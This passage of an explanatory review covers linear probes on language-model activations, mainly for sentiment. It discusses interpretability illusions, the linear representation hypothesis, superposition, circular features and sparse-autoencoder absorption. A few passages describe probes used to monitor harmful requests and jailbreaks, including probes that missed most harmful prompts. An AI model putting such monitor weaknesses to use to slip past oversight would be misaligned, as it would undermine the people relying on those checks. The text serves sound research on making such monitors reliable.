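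Palit and colleagues' most informative feature for predicting the sentiment probe's score appeared in 87 of 100 texts and was about equally active in positive and negative reviews. They think it detects the style of film reviews. If so, it might not activate on either "I love this." or "I hate this." Both scores would then shift by about the same amount, which would put the probe's threshold in the wrong place for plain sentences. But this interpretation is doubtful, because in their analysis of toxicity they describe the same feature as detecting expletives and slurs.

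### Waking a dormant pathway

Causal tests can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that swapping a value along a direction (patching) can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second. The output is always x and comes entirely from the third value. The first value is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant because it is always 0, though it would change the output if it were not.

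The direction halfway between the first two is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). For x = 1 the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). If we replace their projection onto this direction with the projection from x = −1, they become (0, −1, 1), and the output is −2 + 1 = −1. The swap reverses the output without changing the third value, because the disconnected part differs between the two inputs and the swap carries that difference into the dormant part.

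Ablation can create the same illusion. Removing this direction from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which changes the output from 1 to −1 + 1 = 0. The output therefore seems to depend on the direction, although setting the first value to 0 wouldn't change it and the second value is already 0.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. In the prompt, Mary and John go shopping and John hands some milk to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". The researchers used DAS to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP that would make the model favour "John" instead. Swapping only the activation's component along that direction reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by 46.7% on average, but swapping the MLP's entire activation didn't reduce it at all. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in that part of the MLP have no effect on the rest of the model. Removing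 the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions reduced the effect to 13.5%.

A direction found by the same method in the residual stream had an effect of 140.7%, more than enough to reverse the model's preference on average. After a similar correction, the effect was 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion, which is reassuring for the sentiment directions because Tigges and colleagues also found them there.

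Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The small network gives the first objection some support. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of its hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal and turns the other two into a disconnected and dormant pair, but they reply that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

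The two sides disagree partly about what counts as an illusion, but their views are fairly close. Geiger, who helped develop DAS and co-wrote the reply, is also a co-author of the 2024 published version of the paper it answers. Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole component is a sensible check under either view.

### Testing a sentence that the probe missed

Suppose a probe labels "I love this." negative, but the model calls it positive when asked. We can swap activations between this sentence and "I hate this." at the token the probe reads to see whether the model's answer changes.

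| Swap along the probe's direction | Swap of the whole activation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Answer changes | The model uses the direction on this sentence, and the probe's cut-off is probably wrong |
| No change | Answer changes | The model mostly uses other directions at this token |
| No change | No change | The model gets the sentiment from elsewhere, perhaps straight from "love" |

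A swap along a random direction, moving the activation just as far, would show whether any change of that size has the same effect.

If the probe gives both sentences nearly the same score, the swap hardly changes the activation, so it will have little effect even if the model relies heavily on that direction for other texts. The model must then distinguish these two sentences in some other way. Steering could still show whether pushing the activation along the direction affects the answer, but it couldn't show that the model used the direction to understand "I love this."

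A causal test on reviews can't replace one on three-word sentences, because the model may process those differently. A causal test also doesn't make the probe more accurate. Even if the model depends entirely on a direction, a probe on that direction can mislabel plain praise because its threshold is too high.

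## Are concepts in language models directions?

Many concepts are directions, at least roughly, in the models and texts that researchers have tested. Others form a circle or a curve. Sentiment could be a direction in film reviews but not the same direction in other texts. A probe's accuracy can't establish whether a concept is a direction, because a linear probe can succeed when the concept accounts for very little of the variation in the activations, and it can fail even when the model stores the concept linearly.

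The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method such as probing, so their number is a poor measure of the evidence for it.

### What a successful probe can prove

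A linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing, as *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains. A wide network with random weights computes many different functions of its input, and some weighted sum of them will come close to almost any smooth quantity, much as enough waves of different frequencies can add up to almost any curve.

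They showed this in a simulation where the input depended on only two numbers. They measured the probes' accuracy with R², the share of a quantity's variation that the probe predicts. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Once the random network had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovered both numbers with an R² of nearly 1.

Kutluozen and colleagues therefore add a reverse test. An ordinary probe predicts the concept from the activation, and the reverse test predicts the activation from the concept:

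reverse R² = variance of the activations that the concept explains ÷ total variance of the activations

In the earlier invented example, positive reviews averaged (1, 0), negative ones averaged (−1, 0), and style and noise added a variance of 0.676 + 0.424 = 1.1. Sentiment contributes a variance of 1, so the reverse R² is 1/2.1, or 0.48. Now suppose the activations have 100 more entries, each with a variance of 1 and unrelated to sentiment. The reverse R² drops to about 0.01, but a probe that gives these entries no weight is exactly as accurate as before. The reverse test measures how much of the activations' variance a concept explains, which can be small even when a probe can read the concept accurately from one direction.

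In the simulation, an ordinary probe had an R² of about 1 on three networks with 1,024 hidden units, but their reverse R² differed widely. It was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 for a network trained to output the two numbers, and 0.99 for one trained the same way with a penalty on large weights.

Their main experiments used image models. They drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, each with four people and two animals, and probed DINOv3, a model trained without labels, for the figures' 12 coordinates. The ordinary R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for the same network with random weights, though a better-chosen penalty on the probe's weights raised the random network's score to 0.66. The reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the random one.

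The maximum possible value was well below 1, which makes 0.18 more meaningful. Twelve numbers can't explain more variance than the activations' top 12 principal components, which accounted for 61% in one of the two styles. In that style, the positions explained 21% of the variance, about a third of the maximum, while in the random network they explained only 5% of that network's maximum. So training makes the positions more prominent, but most of the variation in DINOv3's activations is still either unrelated to them or related nonlinearly.

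From the smallest version of DINOv3 to the largest, the probe's ordinary R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. This makes sense if a larger model represents more things, each with a smaller share of the representation. It also means that a low reverse score isn't a defect. On two simpler sets of images, trained networks had lower reverse scores than random ones. Kutluozen and colleagues also warn that a concept stored sparsely, in superposition or along a curve will score low.

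They studied only vision models, so we don't know how sentiment in a language model would do on the reverse test. There is some evidence that random features don't explain the success of sentiment probes, since a Qwen network with random weights was close to guessing on sentiment in Lee and Kondor's transfer experiment. The more useful lesson for plain cases is that much of the variation may have nothing to do with sentiment. This matters because a probe learns to handle that variation only as it occurs in its training texts.

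### Linear codes that defeat a linear probe

Conversely, a model can represent a concept linearly even though a linear probe can't recover it. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. In a linear code, every concept adds its own direction to the activation, in proportion to how strongly the concept is present. But if there are more concepts than dimensions (superposition), different combinations of concepts can produce similar activations, and a flat boundary may not be able to separate those that contain praise from those that don't.

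A text contains only a few of all possible concepts, and non-linear methods can exploit this. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give an example with d = 1,000,000 concepts, of which k = 100 are present at a time:

- non-linear recovery needs about k ln(d/k) = 100 × 9.21 ≈ 920 dimensions
- linear recovery needs about (k²/ln k) ln(d/k) = 2,171 × 9.21 ≈ 20,000 dimensions

Many models have activations with 4,096 entries, which is enough for non-linear recovery but far too few for linear recovery. These estimates leave out constant factors, so the real requirements could be several times higher or lower. The comparison is more reliable than the individual estimates. The number of dimensions needed grows roughly with k for non-linear recovery and nearly with k² for linear recovery, a bound from Garg and colleagues.

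*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an even smaller example, with two features on a single line. Let f₁ and f₂ each independently be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and let the activation be x = f₁ − f₂. The best linear estimate of f₁ has an R² of 1/2, however rare the features are. A decoder that replaces negative values of x with 0 has an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.99 for p = 0.01. A low score from a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the feature is missing.

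However, a sentiment probe usually only has to make a yes-or-no classification, which is much easier in this example. A probe that classifies f₁ as present whenever x is above 0.5 has no false positives, and it misses f₁ only when f₂ is also present, which is 1% of the time for p = 0.01. If praise and criticism shared a line like this, the probe would have trouble with reviews that contain both, but "I love this." would be easy to classify because it contains only praise.

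Plain sentences are more vulnerable to another problem that Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe, unfamiliar combinations of familiar concepts. In an invented example with three concepts and two dimensions, praise adds (1, 0) to the activation, film vocabulary adds (0, 1) and a conversational tone adds (−0.6, −0.8). The training data contain praise with film vocabulary, and film vocabulary in a conversational tone without praise.

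| Text | Activation | Mean-difference score (threshold 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Praise, film vocabulary (training) | (1, 1) | 2.4 |
| No praise, film vocabulary, conversational (training) | (−0.6, 0.2) | −0.8 |
| Praise, conversational (new) | (0.4, −0.8) | 0 (missed) |

The mean-difference weights are (1.6, 0.8). They separate the training texts easily but miss praise in a conversational tone, even though every concept has a fixed direction. If each concept had its own dimension, a probe trained on the same data would have put the new text exactly on the boundary, because the conversational tone would lower the score as much as the praise raised it. Representing the three concepts in only two dimensions moves the text to the wrong side. Weights of (1, 0) with a threshold of 0 would label all three texts correctly, but there is no reason to prefer them based on the training texts.

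In simulations with up to 500 concepts, linear probes classified about 83% of new combinations correctly. Sparse coding, which searches for a few directions that add up to each activation, got 92% when it learned the directions from data and about 97% when Barin-Pacela and colleagues supplied the true ones. There is much less evidence from real models. On Amazon reviews, the two methods classified sentiment in Gemma-2-2B about equally well, with 96.8% accuracy for a linear probe and 97.0% for sparse coding. But the test reviews resembled the training reviews, and the researchers know of no public benchmark that holds out particular combinations of concepts in natural text. Superposition could therefore make a probe miss plain praise, but this has not been demonstrated in a real model.

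### The case for one direction per concept

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, identify at least three things people mean when they say that concepts are directions. They can mean that pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen" differ by parallel vectors, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector changes the concept in the model's output while leaving other concepts alone. Park, Choe and Veitch prove that these three meanings are connected in the last layer, where the model predicts the next word.

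The link to probes takes only one step. The model multiplies its final activation λ by a vector γ for each word in its vocabulary, and the probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ · γ). When we compare two words, everything else cancels:

log P("queen") − log P("king") = λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king"))

The right-hand side is the score of a linear probe. If the difference between "queen" and "king" is parallel to the difference between "woman" and "man", the same direction predicts both choices.

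This applies to the sentiment margin from earlier, log P("positive") − log P("negative"), which equals λ · (γ("positive") − γ("negative")). The model's answer to a sentiment question is therefore a linear probe on its final activation, without any probe training. If the model answers correctly about "I love this.", a linear probe that classifies the sentence correctly must exist at that final activation. This doesn't imply that one exists where researchers usually probe, at the full stop in a middle layer, before anyone has asked about sentiment.

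Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, most of them grammatical or factual relations between words. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up much better than the differences between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. A direction computed from pairs of French and Spanish words separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the direction for gender didn't. Adding a gender vector to the final activation for "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen", but didn't make "King" more likely than "king".

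Their direction also leaves out correlated features that a probe can pick up, which matters for plain cases. If French texts were more often about men, a probe for French could pick up gender, but a direction built from pairs of words that differ only in language would not. Park and colleagues suggest that such a direction is an ideal version of what a probe is meant to find.

The superposition hypothesis extends this view to the whole activation. Elhage and colleagues popularised it in 2022, claiming that networks represent features of their input as directions. A model can have far more features than dimensions because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. The small overlaps between them cause little interference as long as few features are active at once. On this view, sentiment has one direction, and a probe that misses plain praise has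 estimated that direction badly or picked up interference from other features.

The proofs cover only the last layer, but most experiments, including those on sentiment, find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this gap between theory and evidence as an open problem. A paper that cites the proofs to support a middle-layer probe therefore relies on a result about a different layer.

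### Geometry that random concepts share

Some of the most attractive evidence for this view has turned out to be weak. Park and colleagues reported nearly perpendicular directions for concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language. Their later paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, described categories as polytopes (shapes with flat sides, such as a tetrahedron) and estimated vectors for more than 900 related concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. But a forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reports that perpendicular directions and polytopes appear almost everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect them.

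The cosine similarity between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in magnitude, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B, so nearly all pairs of random directions are almost perpendicular. Likewise, any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, so the vectors for "mammal", "bird", "fish" and "reptile" will form one whether or not the model has organised them as kinds of animal.

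Park and colleagues also had to choose how to measure angles. The model's output stays the same if we stretch or skew the activations and undo the change in the word vectors, so the output doesn't determine which directions are perpendicular. They chose a measure that rescales the space based on how the word vectors vary. According to Lee and colleagues, later work showed that this kind of rescaling can itself make random vectors nearly perpendicular.

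The criticism doesn't undermine the other experiments. Random directions don't separate French from Spanish, and Park and colleagues had compared their word pairs with 100,000 random pairs. The concepts whose directions weren't perpendicular are also informative, because most of them were related, such as different verb forms. In high dimensions, two directions are unlikely to be closely aligned by chance. The sentiment directions that different methods found in GPT-2 and Pythia were far better aligned than random ones, which supports the idea that sentiment has a direction.

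The choice of measure also affects what "linear" means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. If we count two sets of activations as the same whenever an invertible linear map turns one into the other, we can ask whether a linear probe can read sentiment, because such a map doesn't change the best achievable accuracy. But asking whether sentiment is perpendicular to genre doesn't make sense, because the map can change the angle between them.

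### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that can't be split into simpler ones. Latitude and longitude might form a two-dimensional feature, but if they vary independently, we can treat them as two separate directions. We can't split a circle this way, because if we know where a point is along one axis, we know a lot about where it can be on the other, however we rotate the axes.

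"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. It grouped similar directions and looked at the shape each group's activations formed. The days of the week lay on a circle in the right order, as did the months of the year. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" fell slightly towards Sunday, so the positions between the days also have meaning.

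The larger models use these circles. The researchers asked the models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In early layers, changing only the day's position on the circle and setting the rest of the activation to its average shifted the answer nearly as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 also has a circle but got only 8 of 49 right, about what guessing among seven days would achieve, so it apparently can't use the circle for this task. *Manifold steering*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows the same circle in Llama-3.1 8B and a matching one in the probabilities the model gives to each day.

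A linear probe can still extract a lot of information from a circle. A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so a probe can separate the weekend from the working week, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days because those three days aren't next to each other. Engels and colleagues accept that the circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a plane within the activation space, but they dispute the claim that every feature is a line.

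They also found few other examples and don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them. None of their circles involved sentiment. But the earlier studies of emotion found at least two important axes, valence and arousal, so it is reasonable to suspect that a sentiment probe measures only one dimension of something larger. The probe could then misclassify a plain sentence because it doesn't measure a second direction that matters more for plain sentences than for reviews.

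### Curves and magnitudes

Other codes are not linear even in this broader sense. Lee and colleagues describe 2024 work by Csordás and colleagues on GRUs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. These networks distinguished positions in a sequence by the size of a vector instead of its direction, which gives nested layers like an onion's. Suppose the activations for one position lie at a distance of 1 from the origin, in every direction, and those for another lie at a distance of 3. No flat boundary can separate the inner ring from the outer one, so a linear probe fails even though the two positions differ clearly in their distance from the origin.

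A transformer seems unlikely to encode sentiment only in the length of its activations, because each layer rescales the activation before using it, which discards most of the information in its length. A curved representation seems more plausible. Lee and colleagues list studies that found that three language models represent numbers along a spiral and that a fourth represents the periodic table along one.

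A linear probe could miss plain examples of sentiment if the model represents sentiment along a curve. Suppose sentiment runs along an arc, and each step in strength moves a text 55 degrees further around it. We fit a mean-difference probe to training reviews that contain mild praise and firm criticism.

| Text | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong criticism | (−0.26, −0.97) | −1.34 |
| Firm criticism (training) | (−0.94, −0.34) | −1.97 |
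| Mild criticism | (−0.82, 0.57) | −0.92 |
| Mild praise (training) | (0.82, 0.57) | 1.97 |
| Firm praise | (0.94, −0.34) | 1.34 |
| Strong praise, such as "I love this." | (0.26, −0.97) | −0.43 (wrong) |

The probe labels everything correctly except the strongest praise, which a reader would find easiest. Weights of (1, 0) would get all six right, but strong praise would still score only 0.26, compared with 0.82 for mild praise. A score that rises and then falls as praise gets stronger would be good evidence of a curve. Researchers could easily check for this by scoring a series of sentences from "This is fine." to "This is the best thing I have ever seen."

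### Are directions the whole story?

Even if all these directions exist, they may not explain everything a model does. In 2024 Smith criticised the linear representation hypothesis as vague and split it into two versions, as Lee and colleagues recount. The strong version is that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak version is that some are. Hundreds of probing results support the weak version, but circles and magnitude codes are counterexamples to the strong one. Smith doubts the step from the weak version to the strong one, which people take when they treat a list of directions as a full account of the computation.

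In the case of sentiment, a model might have one direction for a critic's approval, another for affection between people, and another for satisfaction with a product. It might also predict certain words after "I love" without using any of these directions. We call all of this sentiment, but the model need not have a single quantity that corresponds to the word, even if it responds to each kind of text as we would. A probe trained on film reviews would then find the direction for a critic's approval and could miss "I love this."

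Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some" features. They suggest that anyone who says a concept is linear should specify the model, layer, concept and dataset, how much error they will tolerate, and whether they mean that a probe can detect the concept or that the model uses it.

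Di Palma and colleagues' linear probe read sentiment from one Llama model on SST-2 with an error of about 4%. A collection of three-word sentences is a different dataset, so whether the same probe can read sentiment there needs a separate test. An older result shows how much the dataset can matter. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" in one test set but less than 30% in a larger one.

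Training data might also determine which concepts become linear. Lee and colleagues cite work by Merullo and colleagues on GPT-J and OLMo 7B, in which a linear map could connect countries with their capitals but not companies with their chief executives. Relations tended to be linear when the paired names often appeared together in the training text. If sentiment follows the same pattern, praise in common words should be among the most linear concepts in a model, and a faulty direction would be a less likely reason for a probe to miss "I love this." This is only a guess, because sentiment isn't a relation between two names.

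### Black and white, or mine and yours

Sometimes a probe fails because the researcher trained it to detect the wrong concept. The standard example is a small network trained on records of Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white stones. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white were only 62% to 75% accurate, which seemed to be evidence that the network stored the board non-linearly. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes for whether a stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer.

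Both descriptions contain the same information as long as we know whose turn it is. But we need to combine them to get from one to the other:

| Player to move | Stone is "mine" | Stone is "yours" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | White |
| White | White | Black |

A stone is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is not mine and White is to move. This is an exclusive-or, so a linear probe can't compute it from separate directions for ownership and turn. A probe for "black" trained only on positions where Black is to move would find the "mine" direction and look nearly perfect, but it would be wrong about almost every stone on White's turns.

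The network learned to predict moves, and ownership is more useful for that than colour because the rules are the same for both players. A language model learns to predict text, and the quantity that helps it do so may differ slightly from what we mean by sentiment. For example, the first-layer direction in GPT-2 small seemed to track pleasant or unpleasant associations more than approval.

We can hardly tell from a benchmark of film reviews whether a probe has found the associations of words or the speaker's approval. The two disagree in "I enjoyed *Chernobyl*.", so a miss there could mean that the probe measures associations correctly and that we wanted it to measure approval. This explanation works less well for "I love this.", where the association of "love" and the speaker's approval are both positive.

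### When the direction changes with the context

The direction for a concept can also differ between contexts. Lampinen and colleagues reversed a truth direction within a single conversation. Du and colleagues found that most of the difference between matched positive and negative texts lay outside the direction that different uses shared. In the two-direction model of truth, one direction also reverses under negation.

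We can reconcile all of these results with the hypothesis that concepts are directions. In the earlier formula x = s·u + s·c·v, s is the sentiment and c is the context. If we treat the product s·c as a feature in its own right, with v as its direction, the activation is again a sum of features along fixed directions. But Lee and colleagues complain about this kind of repair, since we add the new feature only after the old description has failed. The repair also doesn't help someone who trained a probe in one context and wants to use it in another.

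Sentiment could still be perfectly linear within each context, but these results are evidence against researchers being able to find a single direction once and use it in every context.

### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

These views explain differently why an accurate probe would miss plain praise. We could test them by adapting Park and colleagues' use of word pairs. We would write many pairs of texts that differ only in sentiment, such as "I love this." and "I hate this.", and include similar pairs of film reviews, product reviews and remarks about people. For each pair, we would subtract the negative text's activation from the positive text's, at the same layer and at the last token. This removes anything the two texts share, such as their length or lack of film vocabulary, if it adds the same amount to both activations.

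| View | Why the probe missed the plain sentence | How the differences should look |
|---|---|---|
| Each concept is one direction | It estimated a stable direction badly | Parallel in every group of texts |
| Some concepts take up several dimensions | It ignored a second direction | Different between groups, but all within a plane or a similarly small space |
| Some concepts are curved | Its flat boundary cut through a curved region | Turning steadily as the sentiment gets stronger |
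| One human word covers several local features | It found only the feature that reviews use | A new direction with each new subject |

Single pairs would be too noisy, because "love" and "hate" differ in more than sentiment. We would need to average over many pairs in each group ("adore" and "detest", "great" and "awful"). To see how much of the disagreement between groups is noise, we could split each group's pairs in half and compare the two averages. If the halves have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with each other but only 0.5 with the averages from other groups, the groups do differ.

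The similarity between two groups would also tell us how large the difference is. If the formula with u and v is right, reviews give an average difference of 2(u + v) and plain sentences give 2(u − v), so their cosine similarity is

(|u|² − |v|²) / (|u|² + |v|²)

A similarity of 1 means v is zero and the direction is the same in both. A similarity of 0.6 means v is half as long as u. A negative similarity means a probe pointing along the review difference would rank plain criticism above plain praise.

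Du and colleagues' finding suggests that the differences won't all be parallel, but part of what they found outside the shared direction may come from the particular words rather than sentiment. Swapping activations along the average directions would help separate the two, because a swap along a direction that only distinguishes one word from another shouldn't change how the model classifies sentences that use different words.

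The experiment is most directly useful for a sentence that a probe has missed. If the averaged difference for plain sentences is parallel to the one for reviews, the model has encoded the praise in the usual way, and the probe's error must come from its threshold, a tilt in its weights, or something that shifts all short sentences together. If the two differences are far from parallel, better training on reviews alone won't fix the error.

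## How can a probe be built and tested to catch plain cases?

The best-supported remedy is to include plain sentences when training the probe and choosing its threshold. Other remedies work only if they match the cause of the error. For example, a new threshold can't fix a bad direction. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on harmful requests, hallucinations or factual statements, so their effect on a sentence like "I love this." largely has to be inferred. Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would provide cleaner directions, but they have usually done no better than ordinary linear probes.

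### Better training data

If positive reviews are mostly about comedies, a probe can learn to detect comedies. Training on pairs such as "I love this film." and "I hate this film." prevents this, because whatever the two texts share occurs equally often in both classes.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did something similar for harmful requests in 2025. They trained linear probes on Gemma 2 9B, using harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. They first removed formatting differences between the two collections, then put harmful text inside harmless requests, such as asking how many words it contains, and added jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals) to harmful ones. A probe that relied on alarming words would have made many mistakes on these prompts.

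In the DeepMind test, the ordinary linear probe had a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.999 on prompts from other collections, with kinds of jailbreaks and harmless requests that it hadn't seen in training. The test included AdvBench, where the probes in *False Sense of Security* missed most of the requests. DeepMind's cleaner and more varied training data probably explains part of the difference, but its probes also read layer 20 instead of the last layer. AUROC also doesn't show whether a fixed threshold would have worked.

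Training on pairs can still produce a probe that tilts away from the concept to cancel out style. We can prevent this by training on the difference between the two activations in each pair. In the earlier two-entry example, both texts in a pair would have the same style, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Logistic regression on the differences would then find the sentiment direction, (1, 0). The resulting probe classifies the plain text at (1, 2) correctly but is less accurate on reviews than the tilted probe, so the choice between them depends on whether accuracy on plain texts or on reviews matters more.

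Training a probe on texts from several sources helps when the model's encoding changes with context. In the formula x = s·u + s·c·v, c is +1 for reviews and −1 for plain sentences. If half of the training texts are plain, v and −v cancel in the averages, and a mean-difference probe learns the stable direction u. Bürger and colleagues did the equivalent for truth by using a balanced mix of affirmative and negated statements.

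The training data should also include texts of the length the probe will be used on. Adding long prompts to the training data largely stopped Kramár and colleagues' attention probe from missing long attacks, and a sentiment probe for short messages should likewise be trained on short messages.

### Thresholds, directions and layers

If only the threshold is wrong, a simple fix is to score some labelled plain sentences and set the threshold halfway between the average scores for praise and criticism. For Probe A in the earlier example, these averages are −0.3 and −2.85, so the threshold moves from 0 to about −1.58 and the probe classifies all four sentences correctly. A product that receives both plain sentences and reviews may need two thresholds, or a probe trained on both.

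The mean-difference direction is a remedy for tilt with a good but mixed record. It did much better than logistic regression on role-played lies, but worse in the smallest Llama-2 model. On *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering hundreds of concepts, the two methods performed almost equally, with average AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940. The mean difference takes very little compute, so it is worth trying whenever an accurate probe fails on a new kind of text.

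Moving to a later layer helps if the model hasn't yet combined the words at the layer the probe reads, as with negation in Leung's experiment. But the best layer depends on what the probe predicts. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best layers were 14, 7 and 16 respectively. The best layer for film reviews could similarly be a poor one for "It never disappoints", so the validation texts used to choose the layer should include plain sentences.

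### Reading more than one token or layer

An attention probe can stop the other tokens from outweighing "love", because it learns how much each token should count:

score = Σ aₜ (v · xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σ exp(q · xₛ)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The weights v score each token, and the weights q determine its share aₜ of the total. In the earlier example, "love" scored 2 and the other three tokens scored −1.2 each. If "love" gets a share of 0.7 and the others get 0.1 each, the total score rises from −0.4 to 1.4 − 0.36 = 1.04.

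EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared these methods on two small Gemma models. Averaging did better than using the last token on one collection of datasets and worse on another. Attention probes with eight heads (eight separate sets of weights) were mostly about as good as whichever simple method suited the dataset, so their main advantage is that we don't have to know in advance which simple method to use.

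Another option is to take the highest token score, which also stops neutral tokens from diluting the score of "love". But longer texts have more tokens that could score high by chance. If the scores of neutral tokens are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of 200 is typically about 2.7 standard deviations above the average, while the highest of four is only about 1.0 above. A threshold chosen on long reviews would then be too strict for short sentences.

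We can also ask the model about the text before reading its activations. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tried this at OpenAI with a version of GPT-4o. They put each text into a prompt that asked a yes/no question about it, then probed the activations from the whole prompt. One task was to classify the sentiment of about 10,000 film reviews. Across the tasks, prompting made probes significantly more accurate, especially when there was little training data. It also helped moderation probes on new kinds of text, such as passages in other languages.

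Asking the model about a text's sentiment before probing might work particularly well for plain sentences. If the probe reads the last token of the prompt, that token is the same for every text, and the model can gather the sentiment over the whole question. The full stop in "I love this." has neither advantage. The question adds computation, but if it comes after the text, the model can process the text once and reuse the result for several questions. It also changes what the probe measures, because the model may work out the sentiment only when asked.

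Combining probes from several layers avoids having to choose one layer. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B to detect hallucinations (false statements made up by a model) in answers to questions, then combined the results. They also reused the directions the probes learned to detect hallucinations in general. Some of the probes were recursive feature machines, a non-linear method that can learn several important directions at once.

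| Probe | Accuracy on answers to questions | Accuracy on the general task |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8% | 71.0% |
| Logistic regression, layers combined | 93.5% | 81.8% |
| Linear regression, best layer | 92.0% | 78.6% |
| Linear regression, layers combined | 92.9% | 84.0% |
| Non-linear, best layer | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Non-linear, layers combined by linear regression | 93.7% | 84.6% |

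On the original task, all the probes scored within about two points of each other. On the general task, combining layers helped a great deal, but the non-linear method scored only 0.6 points higher than linear regression on the same layers. A linear probe can therefore get most of the benefit, since it can take a weighted sum of activations from several layers.

A flexible probe may also compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the model. A probe that reads every token can learn at layer 0 that "not" reverses the next word, before the model has combined the two. That is fine for a product that only needs to catch praise, but a researcher studying the model can't take the probe's success as evidence that the model represents the sentiment of "not good" at that layer. Flexible probes can also do worse with little training data, as Hai and Li found with 300 sentences.

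### Do sparse autoencoders do better?

Each direction an SAE learns has a latent, a number that is 0 unless the activation passes a learned threshold. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) therefore describes an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. An SAE learns from ordinary text, so it can't pick up accidental patterns in a particular set of film reviews. A latent that stood for praise might be a more dependable probe than one trained on SST-2.

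Latents tend to miss plain examples. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Gemma-2-2B using a task with undisputed answers, identifying the first letter of a word. One latent was active on most words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81. But it was not active on "short", even though the model could spell the word and an ordinary linear probe classified it correctly. A latent for the word "short" was active instead.

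The "short" latent had taken over the information about the first letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the linear probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of "starts with S" to the activation. Ablating it affected the model's spelling much more than ablating any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

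This is called feature absorption, and it happens because SAEs are trained to reproduce each activation with as few active latents as possible. Suppose that praise lies along a direction p, that the word "love" adds a direction l, and that "love" always comes with praise. The activation at "love" is then p + l. With one latent for p and one for l, the SAE needs two active latents. If the "love" latent points along p + l instead, the SAE needs only one, and the reconstruction is just as good. Training therefore favours a praise latent that is active on all praise except the word "love".

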